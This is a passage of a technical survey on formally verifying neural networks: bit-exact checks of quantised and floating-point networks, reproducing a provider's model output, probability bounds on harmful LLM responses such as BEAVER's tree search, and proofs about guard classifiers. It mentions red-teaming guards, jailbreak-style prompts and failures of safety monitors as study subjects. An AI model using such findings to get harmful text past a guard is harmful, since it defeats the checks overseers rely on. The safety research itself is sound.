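Most of the 25% in the top row probably comes from images that the 6-bit network misclassifies without any attack. It gets 73.4% of the unaltered images right, compared with 94.7% for the floating-point original. At 10 bits, the real-valued verdict was wrong for two images out of 244. Bit-exact verification took longest for the formats in which it changed the fewest verdicts.

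Testing was also incomplete. A standard gradient-based attack found every vulnerable image for the 10-bit network but missed about a tenth of those for the 7-bit network.

Giacobbe and colleagues also tried a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons. At 6 bits, they proved robustness for 99% of the images they tested, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes. At 7 bits and above, every run timed out.

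The same method can compare two runs of a network. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores, from 0 to 100, and put two copies of it into one formula, with inputs describing students who differed only in gender. They raised the permitted gap between the two predictions until the solver found no pair of students that exceeded it. The largest possible gap was 15 points with 9 or 10 bits, 17 with 7 bits and 22 with 6 bits. The average error on test data stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points throughout, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the change.

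### Making the formula smaller

Henzinger and colleagues used a network with the same layer sizes, 52,650 parameters and 6-bit numbers, and added three simplifications.

Dead-branch removal uses interval bounds to find parts of the clipping step that can never apply. If a neuron's sum is always negative, a constant zero can replace the neuron in the formula. Interval bounds lose less precision here than in a real-valued network because clipping limits every neuron from above, so an error cannot keep growing from layer to layer.

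Minimum bit allocation gives each sum only as many bits as it needs. A sum of 784 products of 6-bit numbers can need up to 23 bits, but 11 are enough if the interval bounds show that it stays between −1,000 and 1,000.

Redundancy elimination reuses multiplications. If one neuron computes 3x and another computes 6x, the second product is the first shifted left by one bit. Such matches are common in quantised networks because each weight can take so few values. Two random 8-bit weights are equal about 0.4% of the time.

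The next table compares the result with the earlier encoding, using the same SAT solver for both. The numbers count the problems solved, whether the property was proved or disproved.

| Largest change per pixel | Problems | Earlier encoding | With the simplifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 1 | 54 |

On the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, the simplifications raised the number of problems finished from 52 to 194 out of 264. Henzinger and colleagues report a more than thousandfold speedup over the earlier encoding run on an older SAT solver. With the same SAT solver for both, the median time on the digits fell by a factor of about 560, counting only the problems that each method finished.

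Almost all of the improvement came from the interval bounds. The full method settled 318 of the 391 digit problems, but it settled only 107 without the interval analysis and 88 without dead-branch removal. Switching off minimum bit allocation reduced the total by only three problems, and switching off redundancy elimination reduced it by two. Bound propagation, the main tool for real-valued networks, therefore also made the bit-exact method practical. Even so, the share of problems settled fell from 100% to 56% when each pixel could change by four steps instead of one.

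### Integer programming and larger binarised networks

An integer program can describe the staircase without listing its levels. It treats the rounded value t as a whole number and requires

2ᵏ·t ≤ s ≤ 2ᵏ·t + 2ᵏ − 1.

For s = 5 and k = 1 this becomes 2t ≤ 5 ≤ 2t + 1, so t lies between 2 and 2.5. The only whole number in that range is 2. The solver branches on t just as it branches on the on/off switches of a ReLU.

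In 2022, Yedi Zhang and colleagues presented QVIP, which uses integer linear programming to verify quantised networks. In 2023, members of the same group analysed binarised networks using binary decision diagrams, which store a yes-or-no function as a compact graph. They can use this graph to count the inputs that violate a property, whereas a SAT solver would stop at one. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) cites both methods and addresses a different threat, an attacker who changes individual bits of the stored weights.

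The largest binarised networks in the 2025 verification competition classify traffic signs. Kaulen and colleagues list them at 905,000 to 1.7 million parameters, with about 2,700 to 12,000 input values. They are up to 32 times the size of the digit classifier. But α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for every problem it settled on this benchmark, so the results don't show that bit-exact proofs have reached networks with a million parameters. The competition also lists no benchmarks for integer networks with several bits per number, so its yearly results don't measure progress on the formats that phones and cars use.

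### Is the quantised problem harder in theory?

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. Verifying the real-valued model is only NP-complete. Henzinger and colleagues concluded that quantisation makes verification harder, and readers often take the theorem to mean this too.

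The theorem depends on two assumptions. The specification may use bit-vector logic, which combines whole numbers bit by bit with "and", "or" and "not". The problem description writes the number of bits per value in binary, so a very short description can call for values with an enormous number of bits.

A small example shows how the proof uses both assumptions. Consider the claim "for every a there is a b that differs from a", where a and b are true or false. The network stores each variable as one number with a bit for each case. The number for a is always 01, because a is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The number for b can be anything, and the specification requires it to differ from 01 in every bit. One bitwise comparison checks both cases at once and shows that b = 10 meets this requirement, so the claim is true.

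With 30 "for every" variables there are 2³⁰ cases, so each number needs about a billion bits, or 134 megabytes. The bit width itself can be written in only 31 binary digits. The difficulty comes from packing exponentially many cases into one number, which no 8-bit chip can do.

Alsmann and colleagues analyse the problem separately under different assumptions. In one version, the network is already quantised and its weights are stored in the hardware's format. A counterexample is then no longer than the network's description, and checking it takes one run of the network, with basic arithmetic operations counted as single steps. This puts the problem in NP, and the translation from 3-SAT still works because it needs only simple numbers such as 0, ½ and 1.

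In the other version, the description contains a full-precision network and, separately, the number format to convert it to. The results are as follows.

| Network and format | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Full precision, to be converted to fixed point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Full precision, to be converted to floating point with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
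| Full precision, to be converted to any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact class unknown |

The jump from NP to PSPACE requires both a richer specification language and a format described separately from the network. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the jump to the language in their introduction, but their results show that verifying already quantised networks remains NP-complete even with bit-vector specifications.

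They also conclude that sound tools for quantised networks with linear specifications are feasible without asymptotic overhead compared with real-valued ones. This goes further than the theorems do, because two NP-complete problems can take very different amounts of time. For example, 2ⁿ and 64ⁿ both grow exponentially with the number of neurons n, but ten neurons give 2¹⁰ cases under the first formula and 64¹⁰ under the second. The theory removes one reason to think that quantised networks must be harder to verify, but it doesn't explain why the networks in the experiments are so small.

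### Verifying floating-point code

Most networks run in floating point, so bit-exact verification has to account for rounding at every operation. General-purpose software verifiers already do this for ordinary programs. They analyze the source code, usually written in C, and search for an input that makes the program reach an error.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives an example of an error that bit-exact verification can catch. In real arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), always increases with x. In 32-bit floating point, it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. A proof that the real-valued model is monotonic would therefore not hold for the program.

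NeuroCodeBench 2.0 is a benchmark of 912 C programs, each with a stated property and a known answer as to whether it holds. The property holds in 450 programs and fails in 462. The smallest programs contain a single mathematical function, and the largest contain a network with up to 170,000 parameters. For programs with one 32-bit input, the researchers ran all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values, which amounts to a proof by exhaustion. For others, they built the network so that the answer follows from its construction, or took the answer from earlier results.

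They gave eight verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program. They used the versions from the 2024 edition of SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers.

| Tool | Correct verdicts | False alarms | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
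| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On average, a tool gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. Of the verdicts given, 22% were wrong. Nearly all of the errors were false alarms, which a developer can expose by running the program, but PeSCo's ten false proofs are harder to notice.

Many errors involved functions such as the exponential, whose code is in an external library. When the researchers added the source code of one such library, almost all of the wrong verdicts from CBMC and Pinaka on the affected programs disappeared. ESBMC settled fewer programs because it had more code to analyse, and most of the new verdicts from CPAChecker and PeSCo were wrong.

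Size was the larger obstacle. On average, the tools settled 42% of the programs that contain a single layer with 2 to 10 values, but less than 10% in every category of complete networks. In one category, ESBMC settled 16 of 108 programs. Ten of those involved the smallest networks, which have fewer than 80 parameters. The other six involved larger networks, and all six violated their specification.

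Two categories come from VNN-COMP, where verifiers for the real-valued model had already returned verdicts. One has 296 programs with networks trained for control tasks, such as docking a spacecraft. CBMC settled 80 of them, and the other seven tools settled none. No tool settled any of the 35 programs in the other category. When the researchers translated these two categories into C, they had to drop 2 of the 208 problems with known violations because none of the counterexamples recorded for those 2 worked in the translated program. The 125 "safe" labels in these categories still rest on real-valued proofs, which bit-exact verification is supposed to check.

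The tools have improved since researchers began measuring them, though not steadily. An earlier version of the benchmark entered SV-COMP in 2024, and several teams fixed their tools before the competition. ESBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 295 to zero, partly because the benchmark exposed a bug in an unrelated algorithm. The benchmark's designers, who all help to develop ESBMC, also ran its old and new versions on the current 912 programs. The 2024 version settled 162 correctly. The 2025 version settled 231 correctly but also gave ten wrong answers. The 2026 version gave no wrong answers but settled only 114.

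### Reproducing the output of a large model

For large language models, work on exact arithmetic serves the other kind of verification, which checks that a provider ran the model it advertises. The language model Qwen3-8B has about 8 billion parameters, roughly 150,000 times as many as the digit classifier.

A checker can verify a provider's computation by reproducing its output bit for bit. Both must agree to use the same software and add numbers in the same order, so that any difference in output means the computations differed. They therefore can't use the fast libraries that chip makers supply, which reorder additions freely.

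*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) accepts small differences instead. The model's owner publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the weights and the sequence of operations, along with a tolerance for each operation based on measurements on several types of GPU. The provider runs the model and publishes a fingerprint of the result, which is accepted if nobody objects before the deadline. A challenger who recomputes the output and finds too large a difference can start a dispute. The provider then divides the calculation into parts, and the challenger names the earliest part whose output is outside the tolerance. They repeat this within that part until a single operation is left. With two parts per round, a dispute over a calculation with 1,000 operations takes ten rounds.

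There are two possible checks for the last operation. One uses a worst-case rounding bound, which takes little compute and never rejects an honest provider but can be loose. In the other, a small committee votes using the measured tolerances, which were 100 to 1,000 times tighter for transformers. Yao and colleagues tried to change a model's output while staying within the limits. Up to 2.4% of their attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded against the worst-case bounds, and none did against the measured tolerances. Ordinary use of the model became only 0.3% slower.

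Like DiFR, bit-for-bit reproduction and TAO show which model produced an output, not that the output is harmless. Establishing a safety property would require a proof over all the inputs in a region. Bit-for-bit reproduction fixes a single program, so a bit-exact proof about that program would apply to every run. TAO accepts runs that differ slightly, so a proof would have to hold for all the outputs within TAO's tolerances.

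## What can be proved about a large language model?

Reproducing a model's output bit for bit shows which program produced a text. Proving something about all the texts the program could produce is much harder, and researchers have made progress in two ways. Some compute bounds inside the network, which so far works for very small transformers or for a single component of a larger one. Others use the network only as a source of next-token probabilities and bound the probability of an unwanted answer to one prompt.

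### Four obstacles

The network itself is the first difficulty. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. An attention head computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from that token and each earlier one. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score for each token. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head returns the weighted average of the values.

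Suppose an attention head reads two tokens whose values are both 10, and each weight can lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted average is always 10 because the weights sum to 1. A verifier that bounds the two weights separately also allows both to be 0.4 or both 0.6, so it gets a range from 8 to 12. According to *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026), such errors make the bounds for deep transformers too loose to be informative.

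*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) traces the difficulty of verifying attention to the scores rather than to softmax, which has a reputation as the hard part. If the query is fixed, each score is a linear function of a key, as in an ordinary layer, and an algorithm can find the head's exact worst case in polynomial time. If the query can vary too, the score multiplies two unknowns, and finding the worst case over a box of inputs is NP-hard even with only two tokens. Once the scores can move by a constant amount, no fast algorithm can even approximate the worst case well, under standard complexity assumptions. In a language model, the query comes from one of the tokens in the text, so it varies whenever that token does.

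Text also lacks a natural set of nearby inputs that keep the same meaning. A photograph looks the same after every pixel changes by one step, but removing the token "not" from a safety instruction reverses it. A verifier can cover small changes to the numbers that represent a word, but most of the points in that range don't correspond to any word. It can instead cover the sentences formed from a list of substitutes for each word, but five options per word already give about 95 trillion versions of a 20-word sentence. The number of possible prompts is far larger, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10⁵¹ prompts of ten tokens. A verifier that can only query the model would in the worst case have to try every one.

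Sampling also makes it harder to specify what to prove. A classifier returns one answer, while a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random, adds it to the text and repeats. In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so "the model never writes this sentence" is false for any sentence unless the software excludes unlikely tokens before drawing. A useful specification has to limit the sentence's probability.

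The last obstacle is the word "harmful", which has no mathematical definition. A proof needs a rule that a program can apply to a text, such as a list of banned strings or the score of another classifier. Such a rule will miss some harmful texts and flag some harmless ones. For some properties no perfect rule can exist. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is secure.

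### The largest transformers with robustness proofs

Language models with 70 billion parameters are almost a million times as large as the vision transformer at VNN-COMP, which has 76,000. The proofs there cover colour changes of up to 1/255.

For text, researchers have mostly studied classifiers that label a sentence as positive or negative. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed the first robustness verifier for transformers and tested it on this task. Its bounds were much tighter than interval bounds and also showed which words in a sentence mattered most to the label. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) identified only two lines of earlier work, both on sentiment classification.

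*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) tightened the bounds on softmax, one of the two difficult operations. Its bounds certified more examples than the older linear bounds on three small digit classifiers with attention and on a sentiment transformer that labelled 74% of unaltered sentences correctly. The paper left tight bounds on the products to future work, and Ataei later identified the products as the hard operation.

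Ataei's own bounds apply to a real language model, GPT-2 small, one attention head at a time. The model, released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head has about 197,000 weights. The method treats every product of two unknowns as a new unknown and collects these products in a matrix that must be positive semidefinite. This preserves information about how the position a head attends to depends on what it reads there, which is lost when the two are bounded separately.

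Ataei also proves that if the input region becomes ten times smaller, the error of the bound becomes about a hundred times smaller. The head's true range of outputs and the error of interval bounds both shrink only about tenfold, so interval bounds overestimate the range by the same fraction however small the region is. On every head of GPT-2 small, the new bound was tighter than those from CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

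These are bounds on how far one head's output can move in one direction when the internal numbers it receives change slightly. They don't show that the model would produce the same next word, because the other heads respond to the same change and later layers process the result.

### Proving without opening the network

A proof about the output can skip all of this if it takes the model's next-token probabilities as given. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible first token, then to every second token that could follow each of these, and so on. These tokens form the generation tree. Each path from the root is a text, and the product of the probabilities along it is the probability that the model writes that text.

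A program could in principle follow every path to its end, apply the rule to each finished response, and add up the probabilities. With a vocabulary of V tokens and responses of up to L tokens, there are about Vᴸ paths, so in practice this is impossible for all but the shortest responses. The number of paths doesn't depend on the number of parameters, although a larger model makes each step slower.

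The program can obtain a correct bound without exploring the whole tree. It sorts the probability into three parts: finished responses that satisfy the rule, finished responses that violate it, and text it has not yet explored. Suppose it has found that 0.95 of the probability satisfies the rule and 0.02 violates it. The remaining 0.03 could all satisfy the rule or all violate it, so the probability of a violation lies between 0.02 and 0.05. Exploring further can only narrow this range.

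If a rule bans a word and a partial response already contains it, every continuation will also violate the rule, so the program can count the whole branch as violating and stop exploring it. This works only for rules under which a violation is permanent. Under a rule such as "the response must end with a source", the last token can change whether the response complies.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the tree for rare violations. The total probability of the violating branches found so far is always a correct lower bound on the probability of a violation, regardless of how the search found them. They can therefore guess where to search first, choosing branches where the model's internal activations resemble those on harmful responses more than those on harmless ones. If the guess is poor, the bound is weaker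 but still correct.

In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and used a rule that flags three chemical names. Ordinary sampling found no violation after generating 1,000 tokens. With the same number of tokens, the tree search proved that the probability of a violation is at least 0.0000004 when the model draws from its ten most likely tokens at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. This proves that the model can break the rule. The method can't prove that violations are rare because it never adds up the probabilities of the safe branches, so an upper limit has to come from sampling, with a stated confidence.

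Another approach first cuts the tree to a manageable size. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keep only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a chosen total probability. They pass the smaller tree to a model checker, a program that verifies statements about probabilities over sequences of steps. The resulting proofs apply only to this smaller tree. If every step kept 99% of the probability, the paths remaining after 32 tokens would carry only about 72% of the original model's probability.

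### How BEAVER searches the tree

BEAVER computes both limits for the unrestricted model. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues first described it in December 2025 and have since revised it. The rule must be deterministic, so that the same response always gets the same verdict, and it must depend only on the response. BEAVER does not examine how the rule works, so the rule can be a string search, a code analyser or another neural network.

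The search always continues from the most probable text it has not yet resolved. If the text is unfinished, BEAVER runs one forward pass of the model to get the probabilities of the next token. If the text is finished, BEAVER applies the rule. The search stops when no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes a shell command to list all files in a directory. The rule forbids "rm", which deletes files, "chmod", which changes permissions, and the path of the system's password file. The tolerance is 0.08. The first forward pass gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15, "rm" 0.12, and three other options less. BEAVER follows "ls" first and finds two safe commands, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.18. It then finds "echo ~", with a probability of 0.10, and a command that deletes the home directory, with 0.09.

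After eight forward passes, every remaining text has a probability of at most 0.06, and the search ends. It has shown 0.58 of the probability to be safe and 0.09 to violate the rule, so the probability of a violation lies between 0.09 and 0.42. If BEAVER also rejects "rm" and "chmod" as soon as they appear, it needs only five passes, and the lower limit rises to 0.17. The example also shows how narrow a rule can be, since "echo ~" satisfies it but prints the name of the home directory without listing any files.

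The BEAVER paper proves that no other search order reaches a given tolerance in fewer forward passes, provided each pass expands one unfinished text. A text can't be more probable than its beginning, so every search has to expand all unfinished texts with a probability above ε. BEAVER expands only those, and there are eight of them in the example.

The theorem doesn't guarantee the narrowest limits for a given amount of work. Suppose one beginning of a response has a probability of 0.5 and can continue in thousands of different ways, while another has a probability of 0.4 and ends at the next token. BEAVER expands the first and resolves none of the probability. A search that started with the second would resolve 0.4 in the same single pass. That search would have no advantage once both reached the tolerance, but its limits would be narrower if both stopped early.

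Since a vocabulary can contain about 150,000 tokens, BEAVER doesn't store every branch. In the experiments, it kept only the most likely tokens at each step, stopping at 500 tokens or 99% of the probability, whichever came first. It also kept at most 10,000 unresolved texts. It treats everything it discards as possibly safe or possibly violating, so its probability bounds still hold for the full model.

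### What BEAVER found

The experiments cover five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three tasks. In the privacy task, a response violates the rule if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the Enron email archive. In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ file, and a response violates the rule if it matches any of 64 patterns of insecure code. In the toxicity task, a response violates the rule if the Detoxify classifier gives the full response or any prefix (the text from the start up to some point) a score of at least 0.5.

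Each task has 300 prompts, all of which include instructions designed to make the model misbehave. BEAVER labels a prompt "risky" if it proves that the probability of a violation is above 10%, "safe" if it proves that the probability is at most 10%, and "open" if it proves neither. The table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order. The last column gives BEAVER's lower and upper limits, averaged over all 300 toxicity prompts.

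| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Average limits, probability of a toxic response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 | 0.09–0.32 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 | 0.68–0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 | 0.61–1.00 |
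| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 | 0.21–0.43 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 | 0.76–0.98 |

Over half of the verdicts are proofs that a model often breaks the rule. Proofs of safety are less common, especially for code, where 46% of the prompts remained undecided. "Safe" is also a weak guarantee, because a prompt with that verdict may still produce a violation in one response out of ten.

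Each prompt required an average of 19 forward passes for privacy, 538 for toxicity and 1,139 for code. Toxicity and code prompts took about two minutes each on a server that processed 32 prompts at once with one H100 GPU (two for the 70-billion-parameter model). A full task of 300 prompts took less than 25 minutes. Running Detoxify took most of the time on the toxicity task.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a program that samples whole responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. That program's limits are also correct, but it needs a forward pass for every token of every response, and repeated responses don't tighten the limits. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On code, the advantage was only a factor of 1.2. On the short privacy responses, both methods reached almost the same verdicts,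 but sampling needed 13 times as many passes.

A smaller tolerance ε settles more prompts but requires many more passes. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of open prompts from 176 to 99 and raised the average number of passes from 219 to 6,126.

### What the limits depend on

Each of these results applies to a single prompt. Changing one word of the prompt changes the generation tree, so BEAVER has to start again. The developers also sample prompts at random to estimate how often a model is risky across a whole collection, but that estimate is a statistical guarantee rather than a proof.

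The results also hold only for one decoding setting, which determines how the software chooses tokens. The table uses temperature 1, at which Qwen3-4B has 103 risky, 53 safe and 144 open prompts on the code task. If the model always takes the most likely token instead, the counts are 85 risky, 215 safe and 0 open. A company that changes the temperature after verification therefore has a proof about a different distribution from the one it is using.

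Length is the tightest restriction. The privacy responses had at most 16 tokens and the others at most 32, and BEAVER treated any response that reached the limit as finished. Suppose a model gives each of two tokens a probability of 1/2 at every step. After ten tokens, each text has a probability of 1/1,024, which is below the tolerance of 0.001 used for code and toxicity. If all responses are longer than ten tokens, BEAVER stops without resolving any of them and can only report that the probability of a violation lies between 0 and 1. Even if a model gives its top token a probability of 99% at every step, its most likely 300-token response has a probability of about 5%.

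Reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before the answer, make this restriction worse. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and verified only the short answer after each chain. On the toxicity task, 301 of the chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking reached a decision to refuse. BEAVER could prove the answer safe for only one of them, because a refusal can be worded in many ways and each wording was too improbable to count.

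The rule determines what "violation" means, so changing the Detoxify threshold changes the property. In an earlier experiment with 318 toxicity prompts, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. The limits are equally valid at every threshold, but in all of them a harmful response counts as safe if Detoxify scores it too low.

BEAVER also depends on the probabilities that the server returns. Two runs with identical settings gave different verdicts for 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts in a task, because the returned probabilities varied slightly from run to run. Szász and colleagues described the same effect in ordinary networks, where one input can have several outputs. The limits BEAVER proves hold for the probabilities it received, and they apply to a deployed model only as far as that model produces the same ones. An outside examiner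 also needs these probabilities, and so can't use BEAVER on models offered only through an interface that doesn't return them.

### Weighted automata

A weighted automaton can cover infinitely many responses in one calculation, whereas a tree search has to visit them one at a time. The automaton has a finite number of states, and each transition between states writes a symbol and carries a weight. The weight of a text is the sum of the weights of all the paths that write it, where a path's weight is the product of the weights of its transitions.

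The simplest example has a single state. At each step it writes "a" with probability 0.3, writes "b" with probability 0.2, or stops with probability 0.5. It writes exactly "ab" with probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03. The probability that it never writes "b" covers texts of every length:

0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.71.

If a language model behaved like a small automaton, a verifier could answer questions about it in this way. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a method for extracting such an automaton from a transformer.

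The first step is to rewrite attention as a calculation that reads the text from left to right and keeps only a running total of the weights and a running average of the values. This works for a transformer with one layer and one head, but the printed formula mistakenly divides by the total weight once more at the end. For two tokens with equal scores and the values 2 and 4, attention and the running calculation both return the average, 3, while the printed formula returns 1.5. Removing the last division corrects the formula.

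The query is a further limitation because it comes from the last token, but the running calculation needs it from the start. For a one-layer transformer with no information about positions, a separate calculation for each possible last token would solve this. In deeper transformers, the query in an upper layer depends on the whole text before it, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The method builds the automaton from a table with one row for every possible beginning of a text and one column for every possible ending. Each cell contains the model's output for the two joined together. By a classical theorem, a weighted automaton with d states can reproduce these outputs exactly if the table has rank d, that is, if every row is a combination of the same d rows. The method then computes the automaton's weights using singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a table by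 one of lower rank.

Agarwal and colleagues show that the automaton is exact, up to a chosen text length, if the table has the required rank. If the rank is only approximately that low, the automaton's error is at most a constant times the approximation error. Both results apply to any function for which someone can fill in the table. The method's usefulness depends on a trained transformer's table having a low rank, at least approximately, and the paper does not show that it does.

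The table is also too large to fill in for a real vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens there are about 22 billion two-token texts, so a table that pairs every two-token beginning with every two-token ending has about 5 × 10²⁰ cells. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tried the method on a real transformer because it would take too much computation.

Their paper also proposes a test that samples texts from a model and decides whether its distribution is within a distance ε of a given automaton's. A pass would let someone transfer conclusions about the automaton to the model, with a stated confidence. According to the theorem, the test answers correctly however close the true distance is to ε, but no test with a limited number of samples can do this. The existing test it relies on only separates distances below ε/3 from distances above ε. The paper offers a way of reasoning about automata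 but does not yet connect it to any particular language model.

### Compact proofs of accuracy

Replacing a network with an automaton is one way to simplify a proof. Another is to use mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network produces its answers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses it to prove how accurate a small transformer is on average over all its possible inputs.

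Their transformers take four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Each has one layer with one attention head and 8,320 weights, without the feed-forward layers or normalisation of an ordinary language model. The researchers trained 151 of them, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

They know that figure exactly because there are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and a computer can run each network on all of them. This proof by exhaustion takes an estimated 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. It was feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers.

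The networks' weights show how they work. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect.

This makes a shorter proof possible. Take the input 7, 50, 12, 30. The answer should be 50, and the last number, 30, supplies the query. The other two, 7 and 12, can only act as distractors. Attention adds up one contribution from each number, so two different distractors can't make the result worse than two copies of the worse one would. If the network is right when both distractors are 7 and when both are 12, it is also right with one of each. The proof therefore needs to consider only combinations of a largest number, a last number and one distractor, of which there are at most 64³, or 262,144. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than the exhaustive proof,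 and shows that the accuracy is at least 95.3% on average over the 151 networks.

The shortcut accounts for the missing 4.6 percentage points. The proof assumes that small effects the explanation leaves out, such as the effect of order, always do the most damage possible. As a result, some inputs that the network gets right by a narrow margin count as failures in the proof.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies. One type avoids checking all combinations of three numbers by bounding attention and copying separately. It needs about 2²¹ operations but guarantees only 70% accuracy. Without one refinement in how it combines the errors, the guarantee falls to 35%. Another type replaces some of the network's matrices with their dominant pattern and treats the rest as noise. The best strategies of this type guarantee more than 60% accuracy. With a cruder treatment of the noise, some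 guarantee only 0.0003%, far less than the 1.6% expected from random guessing.

Better explanations allowed shorter proofs or tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a test of explanations. A good explanation of a network should lead to a short proof with a bound close to the network's true accuracy. The paper also lists two later applications of the method, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

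There is little evidence from larger models. Gross and colleagues repeated their proofs on 604 more networks with inputs of other lengths, but every network performed the same task. They expect the main problem in larger models to be noise with no known pattern. Suppose ten components each have an unexplained effect of up to 0.1. If the effects are independent, they will usually combine to about 0.3 or less, because some cancel out. A proof can't assume this cancellation, so it has to allow for a total of 1.0. When each component also passes its error to the next, the worst case can grow much faster, until the guaranteed accuracy is close to zero even for a network that makes almost no mistakes.

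## What does a proof about one component say about the whole system?

Proofs do not yet cover a whole language model, but developers can verify a smaller model that screens its prompts or responses. This guard classifier scores each text for harmfulness and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Guards are usually tested by red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful text past them. A proof could cover attacks that nobody tried, but it would apply only to the guard, not to the whole product that people use.

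### Proofs about the last layer of a guard

In May 2026, Kezins and colleagues published what they describe as the first formal safety analysis of guard classifiers. They trained three guards, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In each, a transformer turns the text into a list of numbers x, and a final layer computes

score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and always rises with z. The proof method covers only this final layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, x has 4,096 numbers, so the layer has 4,097 of the guard's roughly 8 billion parameters.

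To define a region of harmful inputs, the researchers ran 10,000 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hate speech, through each guard, recorded x for each text, and drew a box around the resulting points. Before drawing it, they rotated the axes to follow the main directions in which the points spread, which makes the box smaller. They rotated w to match, so the scores didn't change. In another version, they sorted the points into clusters and drew a box around each.

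The lowest score in a box has an exact formula. Since the sigmoid always rises, the lowest score occurs where z is lowest. Each coordinate adds its own term to z, so the terms can be minimised one by one. With limits lᵢ and uᵢ for each coordinate,

z_min = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b.

If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, the guard flags every point in the box. This check uses the interval method from earlier, which gives an exact bound here because there is only one layer. It takes about as long as computing a single score.

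Suppose x has only two numbers, w = (2, −1), b = 0 and the threshold is 0.5. Two harmful texts lie at (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both have z = 2 and a score of 0.88, so the guard flags them. But the box around them also contains (1, 4), where z = −2 and the score is 0.12, so the verdict is "violated". Rotating the box so that one side runs through both texts would shrink it to the line between them, where z is always 2 and the verdict would be "proved". With thousands of dimensions, even a rotated box has a vast number of corners far from any text.

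Kezins and colleagues found violations in every box they checked, for all three guards. They used two thresholds for each guard, one that balanced missed harmful texts against false alarms and one low enough to catch all 100 harmful texts in a test set. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two thresholds were the same.

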